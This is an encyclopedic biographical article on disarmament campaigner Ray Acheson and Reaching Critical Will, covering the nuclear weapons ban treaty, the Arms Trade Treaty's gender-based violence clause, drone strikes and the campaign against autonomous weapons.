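# Ray Acheson, disarmament advocate and director of Reaching Critical Will

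## Education, the road to WILPF and the work of Reaching Critical Will

Ray Acheson is a disarmament campaigner and writer who works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, and directs its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. They are best known for their part in the campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted at the United Nations in July 2017. The coalition behind that campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), won the Nobel Peace Prize the same year. Acheson has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets based on sensor data without further human intervention, and has written books on nuclear abolition and state violence.

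### From Toronto to New York

Acheson took an honours degree in peace and conflict studies at the University of Toronto, but had become an activist earlier. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), an oral history conducted by the researcher Michal Onderco, Acheson described doing anti-prison work in high school and before, then antiwar work, which led them to disarmament.

As an undergraduate, Acheson interned for Randall Forsberg at the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Forsberg had written the call for the Nuclear Freeze, the 1980s movement that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making more nuclear weapons, and had helped organise the 1982 rally in New York's Central Park, which drew as many as a million people. Acheson mostly tracked the manufacture and sale of conventional weapons during the internship, but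 learned about nuclear issues when Forsberg talked with the interns about the Freeze years. *Alumna Ray Acheson Shares Nobel Peace Prize*, a 2017 profile in the student newspaper The New School Free Press, quotes Acheson calling the anti-nuclear work "kind of an accident".

After graduating, Acheson began a second internship, with Reaching Critical Will in New York, in September 2005. The student profile lists them as director from 2007, while Acheson told Onderco more loosely that they became "sort of the head of the program by 2007". Both statements probably go back to Acheson. WILPF's own publications confirm the post but don't date the appointment. Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page calls Acheson the director and says they represented WILPF on ICAN's steering committee from 2008, which is consistent with a 2007 appointment. WILPF's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) uses the title Disarmament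 Director. The 2007 date is therefore reasonable, though "sort of the head" may describe a role that came before the title.

Acheson earned a master's degree in politics from The New School for Social Research in New York in 2014, while working full-time for WILPF. They told the student newspaper that they wanted "a more theoretical basis" for the job. The thesis, *Still trying to ban the bomb*, covered anti-nuclear organising in the United States, its decline and the hopes that remained for it. In the 2023 interview, Acheson argued that after the Cold War, money and attention moved from grassroots groups to think tanks in the capitals, which worked on making arsenals smaller or safer but did not challenge the existence of the weapons. When Onderco asked whether this meant blaming academics and civil society, Acheson replied that it meant only certain segments of them, and named several academics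 with whom they work.

Acheson does some of that work through Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, a research group on nuclear weapons and related technology. The biography in Kent State University's *International Day of Peace Event* (2021), which the university first posted in September 2020, describes Acheson as a visiting researcher there. In 2023 Acheson said the affiliation was personal and separate from WILPF, and the staff page still lists it. The page also lists Acheson, without a date, as a member of the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of experts on weapons transfers. Acheson may no longer be on the board of the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's undated biography, *Ray Acheson*, mentions the board seat, but the staff page does not. The biography also mentions the 2014 degree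 and treats a nuclear ban treaty as something still to campaign for, so it was probably current at some point between 2014 and 2017.

### WILPF and its disarmament programme

Women who opposed the First World War founded WILPF in The Hague on 28 April 1915. One of them, Jane Addams, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1931. Delegates from the league's national sections around the world meet in a congress to elect its leadership and vote on resolutions. By Acheson's count, the league employed about 30 people in 2023.

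WILPF is antimilitarist, meaning that it opposes war, armed forces and arms production as such, not only particular weapons. Its *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* describes militarism as both a system that diverts resources to war and a mindset, and rejects it "in all its forms". This position differs from ordinary arms control. When Onderco mentioned activists who would give up nuclear weapons and instead deter enemies with conventional strikes, cyber-attacks and sanctions, Acheson would not make that argument. They said WILPF had held since 1915 that the biggest obstacle to peace is private profit from making the tools of war, which substituting other weapons would not remove.

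Felicity Ruby founded Reaching Critical Will in 1999. She headed WILPF's United Nations office, according to The Things We Did Next's *Felicity Ruby*. Until then, activists had attended UN disarmament meetings ad hoc, and outsiders found it hard to get in or follow what was happening. Reaching Critical Will's *Who we are* gives the programme's original purpose as coordinating activists' engagement with the UN's work on nuclear disarmament. Acheson says it was also for officials who were new to the issue or whose governments could not spare anyone to attend every meeting. The programme dealt mainly with nuclear weapons in its early years and later took on the arms trade, small arms, explosive weapons in towns and cities, and autonomous weapons.

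Reaching Critical Will had a staff of three in 2023, and Acheson recalled a peak of four. In 2026 WILPF's website again lists three people: Acheson, the programme manager Emma Bjertén and the programme associate Laura Varella. When hiring, Acheson looks for knowledge of disarmament or the UN, a feminist perspective, and the ability to write on very tight deadlines, since the team reports daily during some conferences.

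The programme takes no money from nuclear-armed states. It receives grants from other governments, mostly for its conference reporting and archive, as well as foundation money for particular projects and small private donations. Acheson had just criticised think tanks for relying on money from the nuclear weapons industry, so Onderco asked how a grant from a European NATO member differs. Acheson answered that a grant for a programme's general work, with no say over content, differs from a contract to pursue a government's chosen goal, and added that they criticise some of their own funders. The distinction is fair, though outsiders have mainly Acheson's word for how it works in practice.

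### The meetings, and what consensus does to them

Since 2002, Reaching Critical Will has reported on the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes every UN member. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee*, the Assembly adopts 40 to 50 resolutions on disarmament and non-proliferation a year, by majority vote or by consensus. The resolutions are not binding, but they record governments' positions and can help lead to a treaty. The programme still criticises the committee as "a resolution-generating machine" in which delegates repeat positions fixed in their capitals and vote on much the same texts every autumn.

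Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, hold periodic review conferences, where they try to agree on a final document by consensus. Consensus requires that no state objects, rather than that every state votes in favour, so a single government can block a text that all the others accept.

The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without a final declaration, after four weeks in New York and four drafts (UN News, 2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to disagreement over a paragraph on Iran's breaches of its obligations under the treaty. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, then sought consensus on a much smaller procedural text about strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. It was the third review in a row to fail, and the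 Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes Viet calling the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is the forum in Geneva where governments discuss autonomous weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so any state that opposes new rules can block them. The First Committee avoids this problem because it can adopt resolutions by vote. In 2023 Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 21, No. 1* urged delegations there to support a new resolution calling for international consultations on autonomous weapons, and presented the resolution as a step towards a treaty.

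The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013 and in effect since the end of 2014, sets conditions on the international sale of conventional weapons. Its members hold annual conferences. At the first, Morley reported in *ATT Parties Hold First Conference*, they agreed to require a two-thirds majority for major decisions on implementation, so no single state can veto such a decision.

On 10 March 2015, after covering the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva for decades, WILPF announced that it was leaving. The conference exists to negotiate disarmament treaties but was deadlocked, and WILPF told the conference's members that they cared more about preserving the structures behind the deadlock than about negotiating.

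Campaigners at these meetings cannot vote or block anything, but they can speak when the chair allows it. In a United Nations transcript from the First Committee's 2025 session, one speaker addresses delegates about armed drones on behalf of 19 civil society organisations. Campaigners can also lobby delegates in the corridors, and Acheson sees some value in this. Acheson told Onderco that students learn that governments are monoliths with policies handed down from the top, when in practice a great deal depends on individual diplomats and what each is willing to push for.

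They can also write things down, which is the programme's speciality. Its newsletters predate Acheson's arrival. Writing for the programme's *First Committee Monitor* in October 2004, Tyson (2004) argued that such reporting gives the committee an institutional memory, and quoted Croatia's praise for civil society's "committed and insightful coverage". Acheson has heard of outgoing diplomats who tell their successors to look up their own country's past positions on the Reaching Critical Will website, because the office no longer has them. This is hearsay from an interested party, but it has some outside support. *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, by British Pugwash, a group that grew out of scientists' opposition to nuclear weapons, refers readers to the site and to the UN's press material for information on the conference.

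During the 2026 NPT review conference, Reaching Critical Will told subscribers in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3* that it could not cover the subsidiary bodies, which were closed to civil society. Some states later asked to close the plenary too, so the account in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) stops at paragraph 14 of the draft document. Acheson was still writing editorials for Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* in 2026, more than twenty years after starting as an intern.

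### The ATT Monitor in Cancún, August 2015

The first conference of the Arms Trade Treaty's members, held in Cancún, Mexico, from 24 to 27 August 2015, is a good example of the work. The ATT Secretariat's *CSP1* lists about 450 delegates from 69 member states, 40 states that had signed but not yet joined, 11 observer states and 10 organisations. The agenda covered rules of procedure, funding, the location of the secretariat and forms for reporting arms sales. The Reaching Critical Will team spent the weekend beforehand going through the treaty text with WILPF members from Cameroon, Colombia, Spain and Sweden, according to WILPF's *Cancun 2015* (2015), and then published a daily newsletter, the *ATT Monitor*. Reaching Critical Will (2015) lists five issues, dated 24 to 28 August, and Acheson signed the lead article in each.

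It is hard to say how many people read these. Reaching Critical Will's *August 2015 E-News* (2015) invited its readers to subscribe, and the intended readers were the usual delegates, activists and researchers. Journalists were at least aware of Acheson. IPS's *Despite Treaty, Conventional Arms Fuel Ongoing Conflicts* (2015), a news agency report from the following week, quoted Acheson on the conference.

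In the opening editorial, *What matters at CSP1*, Acheson (2015) tried to shift attention from the agenda to the weapons. They acknowledged that procedure mattered but listed recent sales, including bomb components from an Italy-based subsidiary of a German company, which the United Arab Emirates had used in air strikes on Yemen. Acheson argued that members of the treaty should refuse any transfer that posed any of the risks named in its article 7, including the risk of gender-based violence, which is violence directed at people because of their gender or in which gender is used to decide who may be harmed. This goes further than article 7 itself, which obliges a government to refuse an export only when it finds an "overriding" risk, a word that gives exporters considerable discretion.

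On the second day, Acheson's *Death, shadows, and profits* (2015) compared the speeches Britain, Germany and France had made in favour of the treaty with their export orders. It cited an Amnesty International estimate that the global arms trade was approaching $100 billion a year, with five countries responsible for 73 per cent of it. Poorer countries receive most of the weapons and then pay for the damage. Acheson wrote that "there are no right hands for the wrong weapons", rejecting many delegates' talk of a "responsible arms trade" and of keeping weapons out of the wrong hands.

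The third editorial, *Here's the thing about transparency* (2015), discussed the treaty's reporting forms. Acheson thought the decision on them was perhaps the most crucial of the week. The treaty requires governments to report their arms exports and imports each year, but they do not have to publish the reports and can leave out information that is commercially sensitive or relates to national security. The draft forms kept these gaps. The Swedish official in charge of them admitted that this flexibility would make it hard to compare countries, but defended it as a way to keep nervous states comfortable. Acheson replied that the treaty's stated purpose is to reduce human suffering, and that public reporting was the "bare minimum" governments could do. Acheson also asked why the United States, which had told the conference that its practices already met the treaty's standards, had approved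 $46 billion in new agreements with Saudi Arabia while that country was bombing Yemen.

*Principles without borders* (2015) dealt with a harder case, arms sales by China, which had not signed the treaty. South Sudan's president had just signed a peace agreement, and a UN report had found that the government spent almost $30 million on Chinese weapons in the previous year. China had told the conference that it exports arms only for self-defence, and only where they neither undermine security nor interfere in the recipient's internal affairs. Acheson judged the shipments by those three principles, asking what would undermine security if arming one side of a civil war does not. This is the most careful argument of the five, because it does not rely on the treaty. Acheson then went further and argued that the treaty's principles should guide every government, whether or not it has joined. This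 is a moral claim, since Acheson conceded that the law binds only members.

*A context of peace and prevention for the ATT* (2015), in the last issue, after the conference had made its decisions, expressed relief that states had only "taken note" of the reporting forms as provisional and had not adopted them as final. Under those forms, a government could leave a sale out of its report without indicating the omission, group all small arms together, and keep the whole report private. According to the Secretariat's record, states took note of the same forms "with appreciation".

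The editorial closes with a passage that Acheson had already used, almost word for word, on the second day. In it, Acheson argues that if states assessed every transfer in the strictest way, and thought of peace and human rights instead of profit, the arms trade "most likely would not exist at all". Acheson was treating the treaty as a reason to end a trade that most of the governments negotiating it meant to continue. The text does not support that reading, given what article 7 permits. The reading is consistent as antimilitarism, however, and it lets a campaigner use a modest treaty for a more ambitious purpose. A year later, at the end of the second conference, Acheson was less sure that this worked. In *Struggling for the soul of the ATT*, Acheson (2016) looked back over the ten years since negotiations began and asked of the treaty, "did it make a difference? Will it ever?"

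## The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, 2008 to 2026

At the Arms Trade Treaty's conferences, Acheson worked with a text that the largest arms exporters had helped to write. The organisers of the campaign against nuclear weapons instead persuaded other governments to write a treaty without the nuclear-armed states.

ICAN began in 2007. WILPF was one of ten organisations in its steering group in 2017, according to the New School Free Press. Acheson represented WILPF in the group from 2008 to 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's staff page. Some biographies, including an undated one from the European Leadership Network, still list Acheson as a current representative, but they are probably out of date.

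### Why the campaign stopped waiting

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In return, its article VI obliges every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, but sets no deadline. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2021), in *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament*, traces the ban treaty to the lack of progress on disarmament. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament, but the agreement did not last through George W. Bush's presidency. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan, but little came of that either. Barack Obama, who had spoken in Prague of a world without nuclear weapons, went on to plan a multibillion-dollar modernisation of the American arsenal. In 2012 Reaching Critical Will published *Assuring destruction forever*, a collection edited by Acheson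 on how nuclear-armed states were renewing their weapons.

Some diplomats and campaigners concluded that any process that needed the nuclear-armed states' consent would move only as fast as those states wanted. Several of the diplomats had worked on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, where the main argument had been what the weapons do to people. They wanted to try the same argument against nuclear weapons.

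The focus on humanitarian effects gave more governments standing to speak. Discussions of deterrence and "strategic stability" favour experts from the countries with arsenals, but radiation, refugees and ruined harvests cross borders, so every government can claim an interest in them. Norway paid for some of the campaigners' work and in March 2013 hosted a conference in Oslo on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which 127 states attended. Mexico and Austria held larger ones in 2014. The five NPT nuclear powers boycotted the Oslo conference and said in a joint statement that it would distract from their own approach to disarmament. Acheson and Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who also wrote a history of the treaty, both recall that this kind of opposition strengthened the movement.

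Sixteen governments signed a statement about humanitarian harm at an NPT meeting in 2012, and 125 signed one at the General Assembly in autumn 2013. But a government could sign such a statement without supporting any particular treaty, and the campaigners still had to propose one.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Acheson wrote *A treaty banning nuclear weapons* (April 2014) with Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons. Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will published the paper jointly. The three proposed that willing states negotiate a prohibition at once, whether or not any nuclear-armed state took part.

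Many abolitionists had until then wanted a nuclear weapons convention, a single agreement that would both outlaw the weapons and set out how to dismantle them. Nobody could negotiate a dismantling schedule without the governments that owned the warheads, and those governments weren't interested. Acheson, Nash and Moyes therefore separated the two tasks. States would first ban the use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer, deployment and financing of nuclear weapons, along with any assistance with these acts. They would settle the details of elimination later, when a nuclear-armed state was ready to join. The three also left the details open so that a reluctant government could not use a badly drafted clause as an excuse to stay out.

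They considered and rejected a ban on use alone, which some governments and activists thought would be easier to achieve. Nuclear-armed states and their allies rely on a credible threat of use, so they would resist such a ban as strongly as a full one, and it might make keeping the weapons indefinitely look legitimate. The authors also advised against asking the nuclear powers to promise not to attack the treaty's members, because this would imply that states outside the treaty could keep their arsenals.

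The authors expected a treaty to affect countries that had not signed it mainly through its ban on assistance. A country in a military alliance could join the treaty and stay in the alliance, but it would have to give up any part in planning for nuclear use, and probably any foreign warheads on its soil. Banks and pension funds in member countries would have to stop financing companies that make the weapons. The authors expected these changes to add to the stigma and raise the cost of keeping an arsenal, though they acknowledged that this depended on how well members carried out the treaty.

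At the Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria issued a pledge on closing the legal gap on nuclear weapons. Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will followed it with *Filling the legal gap*, a table of what existing treaties left unregulated, from transit to the rights of survivors. A UN working group took up the options in 2016. By then the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and a Norwegian law institute had produced *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a guide to the arguments for and against a ban. *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* expressed doubt that states on either side agreed about what they were discussing. According to Ritchie (2016), the two institutes drew on earlier reports by Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will, among others, when they described what a ban could contain. Ritchie had written for Article 36 himself, but his account is still some of the better evidence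 of Acheson's influence, since most accounts of it come from Acheson or WILPF. It doesn't prove that delegates took their ideas from the reports.

### The negotiations of 2017

The General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate a ban, and talks opened in New York on 27 March 2017. That month Acheson (2017) published *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a 28-page paper on the principles, prohibitions and duties they wanted in the treaty. When the talks resumed in June, Acheson and Tim Wright of ICAN were writing *Ban Brief*, a series of updates for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. One update, *Women and the ban the bomb movement* (2017), also advertised the Women's March to Ban the Bomb, which WILPF was organising in Manhattan for 17 June.

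Acheson and others also brought delegates research on radiation and gender. In The National Interest's *How Feminists, Survivors, and Non-Nuclear States Banned the Bomb*, Acheson recalls that delegates were "alarmed" to learn that ionising radiation can harm women and girls disproportionately. The final treaty requires members to give victims gender-sensitive help. In *Mobilizing Feminist Action for Nuclear Abolition*, Acheson (2023) said the treaty had done a lot on gender, which the NPT had failed to do.

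Shetty and Raynova record in *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?* that 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in July 2017. Its members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory, or help anyone do any of these things.

The treaty follows the 2014 design in leaving the dismantling of arsenals largely for later. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires members to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of a joining state's weapons programme. Acheson, Nash and Moyes had also proposed an explicit ban on financing, but the treaty doesn't mention it. Gibbons notes that states had the final say and that ICAN was disappointed that they left out some of its recommendations.

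The Nobel committee awarded ICAN the 2017 Peace Prize for its work on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and its "ground breaking efforts" to achieve a treaty. Acheson did not receive the prize personally. The headline of the student newspaper's profile has them "share" it, but the article names ICAN as the winner, and Acheson told the reporter that changing the world has to be a collective effort. Acheson's own awards include the 2020 Nuclear Free Future Award.

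### Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy

Acheson's history of the campaign, *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy*, came out in 2021, the year the treaty entered into force. Most of it is narrative, but the first chapter sets out a theory of why disarmament is so hard to discuss. Acheson names the association of weapons with power as one of the foremost obstacles and argues that this association depends on ideas about gender.

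Acheson's argument starts from the work of Carol Cohn, who spent time among American defence strategists in the 1980s and recorded their sexual imagery for missiles and war plans. Cohn and colleagues later discussed an Indian nationalist leader who said after his country's 1998 nuclear tests, "We had to prove that we are not eunuchs." Acheson concludes that many people treat the willingness to use nuclear weapons as proof of manliness. This way of thinking also treats strength and reason as masculine, weakness and emotion as feminine, and the masculine qualities as superior. An official can therefore call supporters of a ban emotional or irrational instead of answering them, which lowers their standing and leaves existing policy as the only position that serious people can hold.

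Acheson calls this "gaslighting", a term from psychology for making people doubt their own grasp of reality. For example, when others point out that the nuclear-armed states have not met their disarmament commitments, those states answer that they have. Acheson also thinks the pressure to sound credible distorts the case for abolition, because it leads some advocates to offer other weapons as substitutes.

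Acheson's argument is not about men as such, and its examples include Theresa May, who said as British prime minister that she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 people. Acheson also writes that bringing more women into nuclear policy will not by itself lead to disarmament, because women in the field are under pressure to show that the weapons don't frighten them.

When the treaty negotiations opened in March 2017, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, held a press conference outside the room to oppose them. She introduced herself as a mother, a wife and a daughter, and said there was nothing she wanted more for her family than a world without nuclear weapons. "But we have to be realistic," she added. In a talk during the negotiations, *Presentation on patriarchy and nuclear weapons at the 2017 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2017), Acheson argued that Haley had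 associated the wish for disarmament with being a woman, then set it aside in favour of the weapons that would protect the family. A campaigner from Fiji thought the remark insulted Pacific women whose babies were born with severe deformities after nuclear tests.

Haley's wording fits the theory well, but some of Acheson's other evidence is weaker. Their article for the Bulletin also lists "divisive", "polarizing" and "ignorant" among the insults, and politicians of both sexes use those words about almost any radical proposal. The theory also can't settle whether deterrence works, since a condescending official may still be right about that. It better explains who gets a hearing. Acheson has a point here, because a government that dismisses its critics as emotional can avoid discussing what its weapons would do.

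Gibbons, who used to work on nuclear policy in Washington, recommended Acheson's book to people in that field whether or not they support the treaty. Her review explains how Acheson uses the concepts of patriarchy, colonialism and racism to interpret the story, but does not judge the theory. She refers readers to Kmentt's book for detailed rebuttals of the treaty's critics. *Banning the bomb, smashing the patriarchy* (2022), a review in the journal International Affairs, called Acheson's book "a striking contribution to the literature on nuclear politics".

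Acheson returned to the theory in a working paper for Princeton, *Notes on Nuclear Weapons & Intersectionality in Theory and Practice* (2022), with separate chapters on the economics of the weapons, on colonialism and racism, and on patriarchy. In its newsletter during this year's NPT conference, WILPF (2026) again accused the nuclear-armed states and their allies of gaslighting.

### The case against the treaty

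No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it binds none of them. Nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the ban has not removed any warheads. Gibbons reports that people who believe in deterrence also see the humanitarian evidence as support for their view, because they think the terrible effects of nuclear weapons are why deterrence works. On the day of the vote in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years.

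Critics also think the treaty could do damage, because frustrated governments might put their effort into the ban and neglect the NPT, which the nuclear powers belong to and which provides for inspections of civilian nuclear programmes. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) raised narrower worries about a draft of the text. The draft's ban on nuclear tests repeated the wording of the 1996 test-ban treaty without its detailed framework. The post also raised the possibility that a ruling from the International Court of Justice might one day force NATO countries that host American bombs to choose between the court and the alliance. A campaign to stigmatise nuclear weapons also has much less hold over Moscow or Beijing than over governments that answer to voters and a free press, so in principle it could weaken one side's deterrent and leave the other's alone.

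When a student newspaper suggested in 2017 that the treaty would not disarm the United States or Russia, Acheson replied that "that was never the point". The aim was for smaller countries to act together and change what governments regard as acceptable. Acheson said that countries without great militaries have only the law, "pieces of paper that can help shape social norms".

The 2014 paper had already described a treaty that the nuclear-armed states would at first ignore, and Gibbons confirms that nobody at the negotiations expected quick disarmament, so the campaigners did not make up this reply afterwards. But it means they now need evidence that stigma changes what nuclear-armed states and their allies do, and so far they have little. The mechanism the 2014 paper described works mainly through allied countries joining the treaty, and no country under American nuclear protection has joined.

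In response to the charge that a ban would damage the NPT, Acheson and colleagues argued in 2014 that it would help carry out article VI and support other arms control efforts. Events since then mostly support their view. The NPT's run of failed review conferences began in 2015, two years before the ban treaty existed, and this year's conference broke down mainly over Iran. IPS reported that delegates there seldom acknowledged the ban. Gibbons thinks states pursued a ban partly because the NPT had already lost legitimacy. The worry about uneven pressure is harder to dismiss, but it would matter in practice only if the treaty began to change Western governments' policies, which has not happened yet.

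### Membership and the first review conference

The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not yet ratified it, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report published by allAfrica. Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. The countries that have neither signed nor ratified it include all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, South Korea, Japan and Australia, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

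The first review conference took place at UN headquarters in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Xolisa Mabhongo presided as the ambassador of South Africa, which had once built nuclear weapons and then given them up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February, and the president of the General Assembly told delegates that the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads was likely to grow.

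The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026) and called on every remaining state to join. Consensus was easier than at the NPT conference in May because the governments that rely on deterrence had stayed away.

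The treaty's members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The countries that carried out most of the tests are not members. During the conference, Democracy Now! interviewed Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman whose father lost his sight because of British tests in South Australia in 1953. Neither Britain nor Australia has joined the treaty.

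## Gender, drones and the campaign against killer robots, 2013 to 2024

Acheson was trying to get a clause on gender-based violence into the Arms Trade Treaty while campaigners for a nuclear ban treaty were still looking for governments to begin negotiations. The idea behind that clause later shaped Acheson's case against autonomous weapons.

### A clause in the Arms Trade Treaty

WILPF had followed the arms trade talks since 2006. Before the first negotiating conference, in July 2012, it joined the International Action Network on Small Arms, Amnesty International and Religions for Peace in asking for a rule against exports likely to lead to gender-based violence. The campaign was known as Make it Binding. According to a biography from Medact, a British organisation of health workers, Acheson led WILPF's campaign, and WILPF later said it had "spearheaded" the effort. *The inclusion of gender-based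 violence concerns in arms transfers decisions*, a paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, credits campaigning organisations in general and a group of sympathetic governments.

Campaigners wanted governments to refuse any arms transfer that carried a "substantial risk" of gender-based violence, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Include gender-based violence in the Arms Trade Treaty*. Opponents replied that the term had no agreed legal definition, and that the treaty's provisions on human rights and the laws of war would cover such violence anyway. Supporters answered that export officials often overlooked it. On 25 March 2013, three days before the final round of talks was due to end, Acheson complained in *New ATT text fails in preventing armed gender-based violence* (2013) that the latest draft could be read as excusing some gender-based violence and still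 presented women as particularly vulnerable.

The next draft, two days later, made the provision binding. Acheson, Butler and Tuvestad (2013) welcomed it and thanked Iceland in particular in *Preventing armed gender-based violence*, though more than 100 delegations had wanted something stronger. The conference failed to reach consensus on the treaty, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

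Under article 7, an exporting government must assess whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, or whether someone could use them for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, for terrorism or for organised crime. If it finds an overriding risk of any of these after considering ways to reduce the risk, it must refuse the export. Paragraph 4 adds that the government must "take into account" the risk of serious gender-based violence or serious violence against women and children. SIPRI points out that this paragraph may not by itself oblige a government to refuse an export. A government clearly has to refuse only when the violence also counts as one of the harms in the first list, which is how Acheson and colleagues read the text in 2013. Reaching Critical Will's *Gender-based violence and the Arms Trade Treaty* goes further than the treaty and calls a transfer illegal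 whenever there is a risk that the weapons will facilitate gender-based violence.

The results have been modest. *At Whose Risk?* (2022), a study by Fabre, Giezendanner and colleagues for the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, drew on public reports and interviews with representatives of ten member states. It found no member that had publicly said it refused an export because of the risk of gender-based violence. Some refusals may be recorded under another heading, since most of the governments reviewed treated gender-based violence as part of the general human rights assessment. The study also found that the recommended sources on gender-based violence rarely give licensing officials the information they need. Sutton, in *Gender-Based Violence and the Arms Trade Treaty*, calls the treaty's paragraph on the subject ambiguous and says even New Zealand, a strong supporter of the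 treaty, has implemented it poorly. Acheson had expected the treaty to work partly through reputation. In a 2013 interview for the women's rights organisation AWID, they told Shaw that exporters outside the treaty would still face condemnation from its members.

WILPF also wrote questions for licensing officials to ask, such as whether the importing country prosecutes gender-based violence. Its guidance defined the term broadly enough to include violence against men.

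### Sex and Drone Strikes

In October 2014 Acheson published *Sex and Drone Strikes* with Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, their co-authors on that year's paper proposing a nuclear ban. The three looked at how the United States chose targets for its armed drones and counted the dead. A "personality strike" targets a particular person about whom the attackers have intelligence, while a "signature strike" targets unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern the attackers associate with militants. Most American strikes were reportedly signature strikes.

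The authors suspected that being male was part of the pattern. In 2012 The New York Times had reported that the US government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. A presidential aide called this a "wild oversimplification", but another official said that if fighting-age men were in a house where someone was known to be making explosives, the government assumed they were all involved. In a May 2013 policy, the White House denied treating every military-age male near a target as a combatant. The authors replied that the denial covered only operations outside "areas of active hostilities" and did not rule out using sex as one sign among several.

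Acheson, Moyes and Nash also cited the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which by August 2014 had identified 701 people killed by drones in Pakistan, 579 of them male. This figure is weak evidence of targeting by sex, because an accurate campaign would also have killed mostly men if most militants were men. The newspaper report was about counting casualties, not choosing targets. They acknowledged that difference and the secrecy around American practice, and described the use of sex as a criterion as apparent, not proven.

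They objected mainly to removing a man's protection because of something he cannot change, which they argued would be wrong even if most men in a district were militants. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Presuming that unknown men are militants reverses this rule. It also distorts the record, because an army that uses the same assumption to choose targets and classify the dead will find few mistakes.

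The authors called this gender-based violence, though they did not claim that drone crews wanted to kill men for being men. The attackers want to kill militants but use sex as a stand-in for militancy, so a civilian man dies where a woman in the same place might not. Someone who defines gender-based violence by motive will reject the label. The authors compared the practice to racial profiling, in which police can discriminate even if they are looking only for criminals. The comparison is good, but it works best against a blanket presumption that men are militants. The authors also objected to using sex as a minor element in a larger body of evidence, but there it may make little difference to who dies, and the charge of gender-based violence is harder to sustain.

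Other writers have noticed the same double standard. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* describes a lower bar for attacking young civilian men than for attacking women, and gives signature strikes as an example. Kristin Sandvik, in the collection introduced by Jones, Kendall and Otomo's *Gender, War and Technology* (2018), argues that people regard certain men as more targetable, or less worth saving, because of how they perceive those men's masculinity.

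### From signatures to target profiles

*Sex and Drone Strikes* ends with a warning about autonomous weapons. Some weapons already recognise a target by its heat pattern or radar signature. The authors feared that computers would one day carry out signature strikes in the same way, and that people would die "without another human being knowing the reason".

Article 36, where Moyes and Nash worked, developed this into a general account of how such weapons operate. The designers describe a kind of target in advance, in terms that sensors can measure. Article 36 calls this description a target profile. Once someone activates the weapon, its software compares sensor data with the profile, and the weapon attacks if they match. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that the people who plan the attack do not specify its exact time and place. In *Target profiles* (2019), Moyes proposed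 basing rules on these profiles.

In a signature strike, somebody still looks at a particular group of men and decides to fire, however bad the reasons. With a target profile, people choose a category, perhaps weeks earlier, and may never see the individuals who fall into it. If the profile treats an adult male body as evidence of militancy, the weapon will apply that assumption every time, with nobody there to notice a wedding or a school. Acheson calls autonomous weapons "categorisation machines" in an essay for *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, from the Center for War Studies at a Danish university.

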